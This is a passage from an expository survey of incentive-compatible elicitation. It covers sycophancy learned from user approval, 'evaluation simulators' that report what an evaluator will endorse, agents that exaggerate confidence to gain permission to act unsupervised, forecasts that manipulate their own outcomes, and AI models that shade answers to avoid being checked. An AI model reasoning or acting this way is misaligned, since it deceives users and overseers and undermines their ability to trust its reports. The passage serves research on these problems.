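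The person who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most bias. But OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode can't confirm their conjecture.

The failure of the checks is better documented. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report on the withdrawal, says that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because of favourable results from A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. Those users apparently liked the more flattering model, at least at first. The company had used approval both to train the model and to check whether the training had worked, so the check shared the training's bias and was unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That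 may well help, since people sometimes discover later that advice was bad, but it still measures what users think of the answers.

### Honest agents and evaluation simulators

A reviewer who is always right would seem to solve the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine how far that is true. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021, means training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. The argument uses these premises:

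- Developers can reward only what they observe. They can't see the agent's beliefs, and they can't see the truth about everything they ask.
- An honest answer is the one the agent considers most likely. The agent states a single answer, without a probability.
- The agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so a question means the same to both.
- An answer earns 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.
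- The agent is robustly capable, which means that it finds the best policy in every situation under consideration.
- The answer affects nothing except the reward.

If the evaluator's best guess is always the truth, the agent earns the most reward by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true, which is the honest answer. If the agent also has enough information to determine the answer and is capable enough to do so, its honest answers will be true.

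If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, then on some questions the answer the agent thinks true will differ from the answer it expects the evaluator to endorse. Only the endorsed answer earns the reward, so every agent that does as well as possible in training gives the answer it expects to be endorsed. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator. The auditor that called a part sound while thinking it 70 per cent likely to be faulty was an evaluation simulator, and making it more capable would not have made it more honest.

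Unpredictable mistakes do less harm. If an evaluator gives the wrong verdict at random in a fraction $e$ of cases, she accepts a finding with probability $e+(1-2e)p$. As long as $e$ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the agent's best answer is the same as with a perfect evaluator, and the errors only weaken the reward for giving it. This requires the error rate to be the same for true and false findings. The reviewer who rejects 30 per cent of true findings and accepts 5 per cent of false ones may also err at random within each group, so that nobody can predict her mistake on a particular pump, but the agent can still predict that she leans towards rejection. She accepts a finding more often than not only if the agent's belief is above 0.69, so an agent with a belief of 0.6 does best by telling her that there is no fault.

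The impossibility result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether programs are correct, using only programs that they can judge perfectly. In training, a model that reports whether the code is correct gives the same answers and earns the same rewards as one that reports what an engineer would conclude. Their answers differ later, on code with a flaw too subtle for an engineer to notice. A training method that treats agents the same when they do equally well in training may produce either model, so no such method can guarantee an honest agent.

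Asking for probabilities and using a strictly proper score wouldn't help here. As long as every verdict is correct, the probability that a claim is true equals the probability that the evaluator will accept it, so a model that reports one gets the same score as a model that reports the other.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, perhaps because they are simpler or closer to what the network has already learned, and the theorem doesn't show how often training would produce the simulator. If predicting the truth is easier than predicting the truth and then a tired engineer's opinion of it, training might usually produce honest reports. This would have to be tested for the particular training method, on questions that the trainers can't easily judge. Developers might also avoid the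 problem by using evidence from inside the network, since the theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour.

The last premise on the list, that the agent's answer affects only its reward, makes the agent's task harder than it often is, because it rules out answers that mislead the evaluator. The models that Wen and colleagues trained produced such answers, so an evaluator who is reliable when judging alone may become unreliable after reading a model's argument for its answer.

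## Reports that also trigger a decision

A reviewer who always discovers the truth can still receive dishonest reports if the agent cares what the principal does with them. A manager may decide whether to buy a new pump based on an auditor's reported probability, and an AI system may be allowed to act without supervision based on its stated confidence. Suppose the principal rewards the report with a strictly proper score, and the agent also gains from the permission, purchase or release that a high number brings. Reporting its true belief then maximizes the agent's expected score, but not necessarily its total reward.

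### An expert with a stake in the decision

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who must hold a ceremony in either the town park or a private banquet hall and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance is at least 0.5, and a rental is worth as much to the forecaster as 0.04 Brier points. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.35 loses $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ points by reporting 0.5, but gains the equivalent of 0.04 points from the rental. Exaggerating benefits the forecaster for every belief between 0.3 and 0.5, so the mayor may rent the hall when the chance of rain is barely above 30 per cent.

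Write $h(r)$ for what the agent gains, in score units, from the decision that a report $r$ triggers. Under the Brier score, an agent with belief $p$ chooses $r$ to maximise

$$h(r)-(p-r)^2.$$

At the honest report the second term is flat, so the slope of the whole expression is $h'(p)$. Unless that slope is zero, the agent does better by moving away from its belief, because a small exaggeration loses almost no accuracy reward, while the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration. If the gain comes in a jump, as at the mayor's threshold, an agent benefits from exaggerating only if its belief is close enough to the threshold.

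Boutilier's remedy is to deduct the forecaster's gain from the payment. If the mayor pays the Brier score and deducts 0.04 whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster no longer benefits from a rental, and honest reporting is optimal again. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honest reporting optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's stake in whichever decision the report triggers. The mayor can keep her threshold secret as long as she promises to deduct the forecaster's stake in whichever decision she makes.

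The mayor has to know how large the forecaster's stake is. If she deducts 0.04 and the true figure is 0.05, the forecaster still gains 0.01 from a rental and will exaggerate by up to 0.1 to get one. This does limited harm because it affects only beliefs near the threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the venues.

The expert may also refuse to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall if she hears nothing can get the benefit by staying silent. The mayor would then have to offer at least as much for a forecast. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little stake in the decision, who share the principal's interests, or whom the principal can require to report, such as employees.

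### Raising the bar

Sometimes the principal can't deduct anything, because someone else designed the score and the agent has no money. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a principal in this position who controls only the approval rule, the chance $q(r)$ of granting permission to an agent that reports $r$.

Suppose the auditing agent wants permission to replace suspect parts without an engineer's check. Compared with sending an engineer, replacing a part on the agent's word gains the principal 2 units if the part is faulty and loses 3 if it is sound. Approval is worthwhile if $2p-3(1-p)$ is positive, where $p$ is the probability that the part is faulty, so the break-even probability is 0.6. The agent values each approval at 0.04 Brier points.

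The obvious rule is to approve any report of at least 0.6. But an agent with belief 0.5 can reach 0.6 at an expected cost of 0.01 points, and so can any agent with a belief above 0.4 for less than the prize is worth. A bar at 0.8 works much better:

| Belief | Report, bar at 0.6 | Approved | Report, bar at 0.8 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | yes | 0.8 | yes |
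| 0.65 | 0.65 | yes | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | yes | 0.55 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | yes | 0.5 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | no | 0.3 | no |

An agent with belief 0.65 loses $0.15^2=0.0225$ points in expectation by reporting 0.8 and receives a prize worth 0.04. An agent with belief 0.55 would lose $0.25^2=0.0625$, so it reports honestly and the principal refuses it. The cutoff is a belief of 0.6, where the loss from exaggerating is $0.2^2=0.04$, the same as the prize. The principal therefore approves the same agents it would approve if it could see their beliefs.

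Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score. The bar belongs at the report where the break-even agent's expected loss from exaggerating (the Bregman divergence) equals the prize. Under the logarithmic score, with the same break-even point and a prize of 0.04, the bar is 0.731. The calculation doesn't depend on how many agents hold each belief, so the principal can set the bar without knowing how many good requests to expect.

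The principal can't get the same decisions with honest reports. If it approved an agent who honestly reported 0.61, an agent with belief 0.59 would also report 0.61, losing 0.0004 points for inaccuracy and gaining 0.04 from approval. To deter such agents, the principal has to require a report so far from their beliefs that the lost points outweigh the gain from approval. Agents just above break-even then have to exaggerate too. The "endogeneity" in the title refers to the fact that this distortion comes from the approval rule that serves the principal best.

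Agents report honestly only if the rule ignores their reports. Under a straight-line rule such as $q(r)=r$, every agent adds the same 0.02 to its belief (as long as the result stays below 1), so the principal could recover the beliefs by subtracting it. But this rule approves an agent with belief 0.55 on 57 per cent of its requests and turns away one with belief 0.65 on 33 per cent. If the principal subtracted the 0.02 and then applied a cut-off, the rule would no longer be a straight line and the agents would change their reports. Lovén and Tarkoma show that if some rule can sort the agents perfectly, the best rule is not a straight line.

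With the bar at 0.8, every agent whose belief lies between 0.6 and 0.8 sends the same report. This does no harm if the principal uses the number only to grant or refuse permission, but it matters to anyone else who relies on it, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium, because no correction can then distinguish a belief of 0.61 from one of 0.79. Deducting 0.04 for each approval, as Boutilier proposes, would make the reports honest again but wouldn't improve the approvals.

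### Large prizes and gentle slopes

The raised bar depends on an accurate estimate of the prize. If an approval is really worth 0.09 points to the agent, a bar at 0.8 lets in beliefs down to 0.5. If it is worth only 0.01, the bar keeps out good agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7. For an AI system, the prize depends on how its training weighed being allowed to act against being accurate, and an overseer may have only a rough idea of that. Lovén and Tarkoma also assume that the principal commits to its rule in advance, that the agent finds its best report, that its belief is the true chance of success, and that the two deal with each other only once. (An agent that expects future dealings may also care about its reputation, which changes the size of the prize.)

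A principal that can influence training can also multiply the accuracy score by four. The same approval is then worth 0.01 points instead of 0.04, so the correct bar falls to 0.7 and fewer agents exaggerate.

If the prize is too large, no bar is high enough to keep out all the agents the principal wants to reject. Under the Brier score, an agent with the break-even belief of 0.6 loses only $0.4^2=0.16$ points in expectation by reporting 1, the highest possible report. With a prize of 0.25, every agent with a belief above 0.5 would report 1 to clear a bar set there. The principal can reduce the expected prize to $0.64\times0.25=0.16$ by approving a report of 1 only 64 per cent of the time. This moves the dividing line back to 0.6, but the principal then rejects 36 per cent of the requests it would like to grant. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because a report of 1 risks an unlimited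 loss. For a prize of 0.25, its bar would be about 0.88.

Some organisations may dislike a rule under which a tiny difference in the report decides everything. A gradual rule can sort agents equally well if it is steep enough. To keep out agents below break-even, the chance of approval after a report $r$ between 0.6 and 0.8 must not exceed

$$\frac{(r-0.6)^2}{0.04},$$

and it has to reach 1 at 0.8. A straight line that rises from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at a report of 0.8 meets both conditions. Its slope is 10, and Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no gentler rule can sort the agents perfectly. Under the Brier score the minimum is always 2 divided by the distance from the break-even point to the bar.

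Suppose the line rises from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.8 instead, with a slope of 5. Each agent then exaggerates by 0.1, because it would lose more than it gained by exaggerating further. An agent with belief 0.58 reports 0.68 and wins approval 40 per cent of the time, although the principal would rather refuse it. An agent with belief 0.65 reports 0.75 and misses approval a quarter of the time. When the slope is only slightly too shallow, the loss is tiny, because it shrinks with the cube of the shortfall in slope.

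### When the decision hides the other outcomes

If the principal refuses the auditor's request, an engineer opens the part, so the principal finds out either way whether the fault was real. In many other decisions, the principal sees only the outcome of the option it chose. A company that builds a solar plant never learns what a wind farm would have earned, so it can't score a forecast of the wind farm's earnings. An agent may then misreport even if it has no interest of its own in which one the company builds.

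Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) retells in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Two actions have a 0.5 and a 0.25 chance of a good outcome, and the principal takes whichever one the agent reports as more likely to succeed. Under the logarithmic score, an honest agent expects −0.69 points, because the principal takes the first action and a 0.5 chance is the hardest to forecast. If the agent instead reports 0.2 for the first action and an honest 0.25 for the second, the principal takes the second and the agent expects −0.56. The agent therefore expects a better score if it steers the principal towards the more predictable action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the principal always takes the best-looking action.

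The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast for each possible action, and each is paid according to how much their revision improves the forecast's score. The principal acts on the final forecasts and cancels the payments for the actions it didn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a choice between solar and wind. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

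If she says so, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, on a quadratic score that counts both outcomes. Her report on solar is truthful, but her claim about wind leads the company to an investment that she thinks is worse.

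The remedy of Chen and colleagues is to give every action some chance of selection and to divide the score by that chance. If the principal takes action $a$ with probability $R_a$ and would normally pay a score of $S_a$, the forecaster expects

$$\sum_a R_a\,\frac{S_a}{R_a}=\sum_a S_a,$$

as if the principal had tried every action and scored every forecast. In the solar and wind case, honesty now earns her the expected 2/9 whatever the company prefers. The lie about wind would cost her 8/25, more than the correction to solar earns. Some such randomness is unavoidable in a market, because a forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an action that the company will certainly not take.

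Under this remedy, a company that gives the less promising investment a 1 per cent chance has to make that investment one time in a hundred, knowing that it is probably a mistake. Forecasters may reasonably doubt that the company would follow through. The payments also vary more widely. If a single expert gave this rarely chosen investment a 0.4 chance of success, and the company made it and it succeeded, the expert would lose 36 points instead of 0.36. Hudson adds that training a model this way takes more data as the chance of trying an action shrinks.

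A principal that needs only good advice can ask a single expert to recommend an action and pay the expert a share of the profit. Decision scoring rules depend on the action taken as well as the forecast and the outcome, and some can reward both the recommendation and a forecast of its result. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used one such reward to train language models, scoring answers instead of actions. Applied to actions, the reward is one point if the action succeeds, minus the Brier score of the stated chance of success. An honest forecast of $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, which is 0.16 for wind and 0.11 for solar, so the expert recommends wind and reports 0.4.

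The company can now follow the advice every time. But it learns nothing reliable about the action it rejected, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine several experts in this way. The payment also has to rise with what the principal values. This is easy when the principal values profit, but Hudson points out that people often find it hard to specify what they want, which is one reason to ask an AI system for forecasts.

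### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also alter the event directly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. After a published forecast of $r$, the actual chance of a run is

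$$f(r)=r-1.5\,(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

A forecast is honest here if it is still the forecaster's belief after publication, so that $f(r)=r$. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point, and this bank has three: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each is accurate once the newspaper has printed it. The Brier score gives the system a reason to prefer something else:

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
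|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | −0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.054 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, since it raises the actual chance of a run to only about 95 per cent, and a forecast of 10 per cent would probably have avoided the run.

The slope of the expected score shows where the incentive comes from:

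$$2\,(f(r)-r)+f'(r)\,(2r-1).$$

The first term pushes the forecast towards the actual chance, as in any Brier score. The second rewards the forecaster for making the event more predictable. At a fixed point the first term is zero, and the second is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is 0.5. Otherwise the forecaster gains by moving away from the honest report.

This can happen even when influence is weak and there is only one honest answer. Suppose a forecast of a parts shortage makes customers stock up, so that each extra 10 points of forecast adds 3 points to the actual chance, and the only fixed point is 0.7. The Brier score is highest at a forecast of 0.85, which makes the actual chance 0.745. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails in some such cases. They also show that if the influence varies smoothly and at random, the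 best forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best forecast under the Brier score and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

For yes-or-no events, a principal that knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a score that makes the error as small as it likes. At the best forecast $r$, the error is $f'(r)$ times $G'(r)/G''(r)$, where $G$ is the expected score of an honest report when forecasts have no influence. If $G(r)=e^{kr}$, that ratio is $1/k$. To keep the error in the shortage example at 0.01, $k$ must be 30.

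But a misreport near 0.75 then lowers the agent's expected score over three million times as much as the same misreport near 0.25, so the agent has almost no reason to be careful with low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has some imbalance of this kind, and that with three or more outcomes no score can make the error arbitrarily small. The agent would also still prefer some honest forecasts to others. At the bank, this score makes 0.9 far more attractive than 0.1.

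All of this assumes that the forecaster takes its influence on the outcome into account when choosing a forecast. A model that treats past outcomes as given and adjusts its forecasts to match them behaves differently. In the shortage example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to an actual chance of 0.64. If the next forecast is 0.64, the chance becomes 0.682, and the sequence settles at the honest forecast of 0.7. For the bank, repeated updates lead to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. The newspaper's final forecast therefore depends on where the updates happen to start, but the model isn't trying to cause a bank run. According to Hudson, the incentive to influence outcomes could return if a model searches for forecasts that will score well, if developers keep whichever of many models scored best, or if a model trained only on historical data discovers after release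 that it can influence events.

### Forecasters in competition

A principal can avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen under each possible response. A regulator could ask for the chance of a bank run if it guarantees deposits and the chance if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's response, it can't change either chance. But the regulator will use the answers to choose a response and will see only what happens under that one, which brings back the problem Othman and Sandholm found.

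Hudson's solution is to ask at least two agents and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero. An agent no longer gains by steering the principal towards a more predictable action, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. The principal follows an optimistic rule, considering only the most favourable forecast for each action and then taking the action that looks best.

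Suppose again that the two actions have chances of 0.5 and 0.25, and that the agents are scored with the Brier score. If one agent reports 0.2 for the first action and the other reports 0.5, the principal believes the 0.5 and takes that action, and the first agent loses $0.3^2=0.09$ points to the second. If both report 0.2, the principal takes the second action and neither agent gains anything. Either could switch to 0.5 and win 0.09 points, so the shared lie isn't stable. An agent also loses points by overstating a bad action. If it reports 0.9 for the second action, the principal takes that action and the agent loses $0.65^2$, or about 0.42 points.

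Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own report, the principal takes its most preferred action and all the agents report honestly on that action. They have no strict reason to be accurate about the other actions. With exactly two agents, the principal can usually average their forecasts instead of believing the more optimistic one. Hudson also shows that only zero-sum scores can guarantee that the principal takes its preferred action and gets honest reports about it. In a toy environment, models trained on a zero-sum score didn't learn to manipulate the outcome, and the training removed manipulation that models had learned earlier.

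The theorem assumes that every agent knows the true probabilities. Without this assumption, an agent can gain by exaggerating. Suppose both agents know that the first action has a 0.5 chance of success. The second has a 0.3 chance, but only one agent knows this, and the other honestly reports 0.05. If the better-informed agent reports 0.51 for the second action, the principal takes it. That agent loses $0.21^2$, or 0.044 points, for exaggerating, but gains $0.25^2$, or 0.063, from its rival's larger error. The principal ends up with a 0.3 chance of success instead of 0.5.

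Hanson's decision market fails for a similar reason, because it also pays each forecaster relative to someone else. In the solar and wind example, the last forecaster profits by getting the company to choose the action her predecessor was wrong about. Copies of one model with access to the same data might come close to meeting Hudson's assumption, but human experts rarely will, since principals usually consult several experts to draw on their different knowledge.

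## Reputation when only some answers are checked

Most people who rely on an expert or an AI system never announce a scoring rule. They judge the source's ability from what it says and from the few answers they happen to check, and they return to sources that seem capable. A source that wants them to return has to consider how capable each answer makes it look, and an honest answer often isn't the one that makes it look most capable.

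### When agreement looks like ability

In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed that a source can gain a reputation for quality by agreeing with its readers. In their model a source names one of two possible states of the world. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) explains the result by comparing how often good and bad sources name the state that readers already think is more likely.

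Suppose a tenth of parts are faulty. An able auditor always identifies them correctly, while a weaker one is right about 80 per cent of parts, whether sound or faulty. The able auditor calls 90 per cent of parts sound. The weaker one, if honest, calls only 74 per cent sound, because it wrongly calls a fifth of the sound parts faulty. Suppose also that the principal checks nothing and initially thinks she is equally likely to have either auditor. She should then put the chance that the auditor is able at 55 per cent after hearing "sound" and at 28 per cent after hearing "faulty".

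The weaker auditor gains by suppressing fault reports until "faulty" and "sound" answers leave the principal with the same estimate of its ability. In 100 parts, its tests flag 26 as faulty, of which 8 really are. To match the able auditor, it reports only 10 of the 26, and if it picks them at random, the principal hears about 3 of the 10 real faults. The incentive comes entirely from the prior expectation that most parts are sound. If half of all parts were faulty, both auditors would call half of them sound, so a "sound" answer would reveal nothing about the auditor's ability.

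### Caution and exaggeration

Experts can still face pressure to conform when every report is checked. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants to seem well informed to an observer who always learns the truth afterwards. "Cheap talk" means that no report carries a direct penalty. In the paper's two-state example, the expert doesn't know its own ability and being right improves its reputation, so it names whichever state it thinks is more likely. Honest reporting is possible only if the expert's average accuracy is at least as high as the prior probability of the more likely state.

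An auditor with an average accuracy of 80 per cent fails that test in a plant where 90 per cent of parts are sound. When its instruments indicate a fault, the auditor puts the chance of a fault at 31 per cent. This is three times the base rate but still below half, so the auditor calls the part sound. It therefore calls every part sound, and its reports carry no information.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty is impossible, outside exceptional cases, when experts give estimates on a continuous scale. The direction of the distortion depends on what the expert knows about her own ability and on what the observer expects to hear. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out the case of a forecaster who doesn't know her ability. Suppose a manager expects a pump to last 40 more months, the forecaster's test suggests 60, and her honest estimate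 is halfway between, at 50. If the manager believes she is honest, he can work out the test result from her estimate, and he will later judge her by how close that result was to the truth. She expects the truth to be about 50, so she wants him to think her test result was 50. She therefore reports 45, the honest estimate for a test result of 50.

An expert who knows its own ability may instead exaggerate to seem more able. Able experts put more weight on their own evidence, so their honest estimates tend to lie farther from what everyone expected. If the observer takes each report to be the expert's honest estimate, a report far from expectations suggests ability. But if the observer expects experts to report the raw test result, even an expert who knows its ability stays cautious, though abler experts are less cautious.

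In equilibrium, an observer who understands these distortions allows for them, so they can't fully succeed, and the reports become vague. For example, the forecaster may reveal only whether the pump will last longer or shorter than expected. Such forecasts aren't biased on average, but they leave out some of what she knows.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the two-state model in a laboratory. Each ball had a coloured shell, which the reporter saw, and a coloured core, which both players saw only later. In one urn the shell and core always matched, and in the other their colours were unrelated. The reporter earned more when the evaluator thought the ball was more likely to have come from the matching urn. Reporters could misreport the shell's colour only when it was orange, the less common core colour. When 60 per cent of cores were blue, an orange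 shell meant a 67 per cent chance of an orange core, so honesty could be an equilibrium. When 80 per cent were blue, the chance fell to 43 per cent and honesty could not be an equilibrium.

As the theory predicts, reporters were more honest in the more uncertain case, but many misreported there too. The evaluators had trouble learning what the reporters were doing. In the less uncertain case, where reporters misreported more, evaluators reacted more strongly to whether a report proved right. When a computer that trusted every report replaced the human evaluators, reporters in the more uncertain case learned to be honest.

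### Honest advisers who fear looking biased

An observer may also doubt an adviser's motives. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an honest adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that she may favour one side. Suppose a manager thinks there is an even chance that his adviser secretly works for a pump supplier, in which case she would always recommend replacing the pump. Her evidence is right three quarters of the time, and before she speaks, replacing the pump and keeping it are equally likely to be correct.

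If she recommends replacement and is right, the manager's belief in her honesty falls from 50 to 43 per cent. If she is wrong, it falls to 20 per cent. If she recommends keeping the pump, he concludes that she is honest, whatever happens to the pump. She therefore has a reason to suppress good evidence for replacement so that he will listen to her next time. If later decisions matter enough to her, she conveys nothing about the present one. More checking wouldn't help, because even a correct recommendation to replace the pump damages her reputation.

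This depends on the manager suspecting a bias in one known direction. If the manager thought her equally likely to be biased for or against replacement, she could report either kind of evidence honestly, at least with two possible signals. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position to help their reputations. In Morris's model, concern for reputation can also restrain biased advisers and help the manager identify them, and these benefits may outweigh the lost information.

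### A weaker model behind an advertised standard

Cheng and Reshidi ask when an AI company would want its model to agree with users even though agreement earns nothing. For example, a company might advertise how well its model does on graduate mathematics. A user with a question about pumps doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable on that subject, and the company would like her to think it is.

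The user and the company share a correct prior on the quantity she asks about, a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $1/\tau_0$. The model receives a noisy signal, and its honest estimate moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way from $\mu_0$ to the signal. This fraction is $\beta_H$ (the advertised precision) for a model as good as advertised and $\beta_L$ (the domain precision) for the weaker model.

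In one of their illustrations, $\beta_H=0.97$ and $\beta_L=0.3$. Suppose a manager expects a pump to last 40 months, with a standard deviation of 10. If the signal is 60 months, these values make the advertised model's honest estimate 59.4 months and the weaker model's 46 months.

$T$ is the distance between the weaker model's honest estimate and the user's expectation, and $r(T)$ is the distance the model reports. An answer is sycophantic if $r(T)$ is closer to zero than $T$ is, and exaggerated if it is farther from zero. Some movement towards the user's view is honest, because her prior contains information.

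The company chooses the policy $r$ in advance, and the user knows it. She checks an answer with probability $\alpha$, which may depend on how far the answer lies from her expectation, and a check reveals the truth. She then updates her belief about which model she is dealing with. The company wants to maximise the expected logarithm of the odds she gives to the advertised one. Cheng and Reshidi show that this is the same as minimising

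$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_r\,\|\,P_H)+D_0\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]+\frac{1}{2v_H}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,(r(T)-T)^2\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of the weaker model's answers, $Q_r$, differs from the distribution of the advertised model's answers, $P_H$. Honest estimates from the weaker model cluster around the user's expectation, so even if nobody checks them, they are evidence that the model is weaker than advertised.

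The middle term is the cost of exposure. The truth tends to lie farther from a weaker model's estimates, so checking even an honest answer lowers the user's log-odds by an average of

$$D_0=\tfrac12\left[\frac{1-\beta_L}{1-\beta_H}-1-\ln\frac{1-\beta_L}{1-\beta_H}\right],$$

which is about 9.6 in the pump example. The last term is the extra damage when a check exposes an answer that the policy has moved away from the honest estimate. Here $v_H=(1-\beta_H)/\tau_0$ is the uncertainty that remains after the advertised model has answered.

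Truthful reporting never minimises this loss, whatever the pattern of checking. A small distortion carries almost no penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion, so honesty could be best only if checking exactly cancelled the gain from imitation at every possible answer. Checking can't do this for extreme answers. The farther an answer lies from the user's expectation, the more often the advertised model gives it relative to an honest weaker model, and this ratio has no upper limit, while the penalty for exposure can never exceed $D_0$.

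### Checking every answer equally often

If the user checks a fixed share $a$ of answers, the exposure cost is the same under every policy. The best policy multiplies every honest $T$ by a factor $k$ that solves

$$\frac{1}{\beta_L k}-\frac{k}{\beta_H}=\frac{a(k-1)}{1-\beta_H}.$$

This factor is always greater than 1, so the model exaggerates. If the honest estimate for the pump is 50 months, 10 more than the manager expects, the best reports are:

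| Share of answers checked | Factor | Reported life in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 58.0 |
| 10% | 1.34 | 53.4 |
| 25% | 1.19 | 51.9 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 51.1 |
| All | 1.06 | 50.6 |

Checking a tenth of the answers removes more than half of the exaggeration, but some remains even when all of them are checked. Cheng and Reshidi's result is the opposite of Gentzkow and Shapiro's because the answers are estimates of a continuous quantity. When there are only two states, a better source names the expected state more often, but when the quantity is continuous, a better source's estimates are more spread out, so a company that wants to imitate one has to make bolder estimates.

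### Checking the surprising answers

People often check an answer only when it differs from what they expected. This gives the company a reason to prefer answers that are less likely to be checked. Its target changes from the advertised model's distribution $P_H$ to a version of $P_H$ in which each answer's weight is multiplied by $e^{-D_0\alpha}$. In the pump example, an answer that the manager checks a quarter of the time keeps about one eleventh of its weight, while an answer she never checks keeps all of it.

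Cheng and Reshidi computed the best policy for a checking rate that rises from zero towards a quarter as the answer moves further from the manager's expectation. She would check about 2 per cent of answers one month away and 23 per cent of answers five months away. The model shades its answer towards her view whenever its honest estimate is within about 8 months of hers, which covers 85 per cent of cases. Beyond that, the checking rate has levelled off, so shading barely reduces the chance of a check and the model exaggerates again.

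The trade-off is easiest to calculate when the advertised model is almost perfect. The company then chooses the reported distance $y$ for an honest estimate $t$ to minimise

$$\alpha(|y|)\,\big[v_L+(y-t)^2\big],$$

where $v_L$ is the uncertainty left after the weaker model's honest estimate. Suppose $v_L$ is 70, the honest estimate is 10 months above expectation, and the manager checks 20 per cent of answers plus 1 percentage point for each month of surprise. The honest report gives $0.30\times70=21$. A report of 8.75 months gives about 20.6, the minimum. The model has shaded its answer by more than a month to reduce the chance of a check from 30 to 28.75 per cent.

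High enough advertised precision provably makes the model sycophantic throughout any fixed range where more surprising answers are checked more often. Sycophancy learned from human approval depends on people rewarding agreement, but the incentive here would remain even if developers removed every such reward from training.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The exact policies depend on the company committing to them in advance. A company that chose each answer afresh would be in much the same position as Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert, whose reports become coarse. Cheng and Reshidi argue that a company sets its policy during training and can't reconsider it for each query, which seems reasonable. But training must also produce a model that recognises where it is weak and what the user expects, and the paper doesn't show that ordinary training does this.

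The assumption that users know the policy is less plausible. The manager sees one answer about one pump, and the evaluators in the laboratory failed to work out much simpler strategies. If users instead take every answer as an honest estimate, exaggeration without checks has no upper limit, because every extra month away from expectation makes the advertised model look more likely. The incentive to avoid checks remains. Under the computed checking rule, a small move towards the manager's view still improves the model's reputation when its honest estimate is 5 months away, but not when it is 6 months away. The argument about scrutiny is therefore more robust than the precise exaggeration factors or the claim that honesty is never optimal.

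Both distortions arise only if the company wants its model to look as reliable as advertised and the user doesn't know whether it is. If the company published believable accuracy figures for each topic, the user would have nothing left to infer, and this motive would disappear. The model's answer is also a single number with no stated confidence. Adding a confidence level wouldn't necessarily help, because a company that wants to hide a weakness could misstate that too.

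Cheng and Reshidi take the pattern of checking as given, though it isn't always sensible. A bold answer is more likely to have come from the better model, so a user who cares only about accuracy gains less from checking it. Checking surprising answers more often is rational if the stakes rise fast enough with surprise, as when a manager would be blamed for replacing a pump early but not for following the usual schedule.

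### Differences between topics

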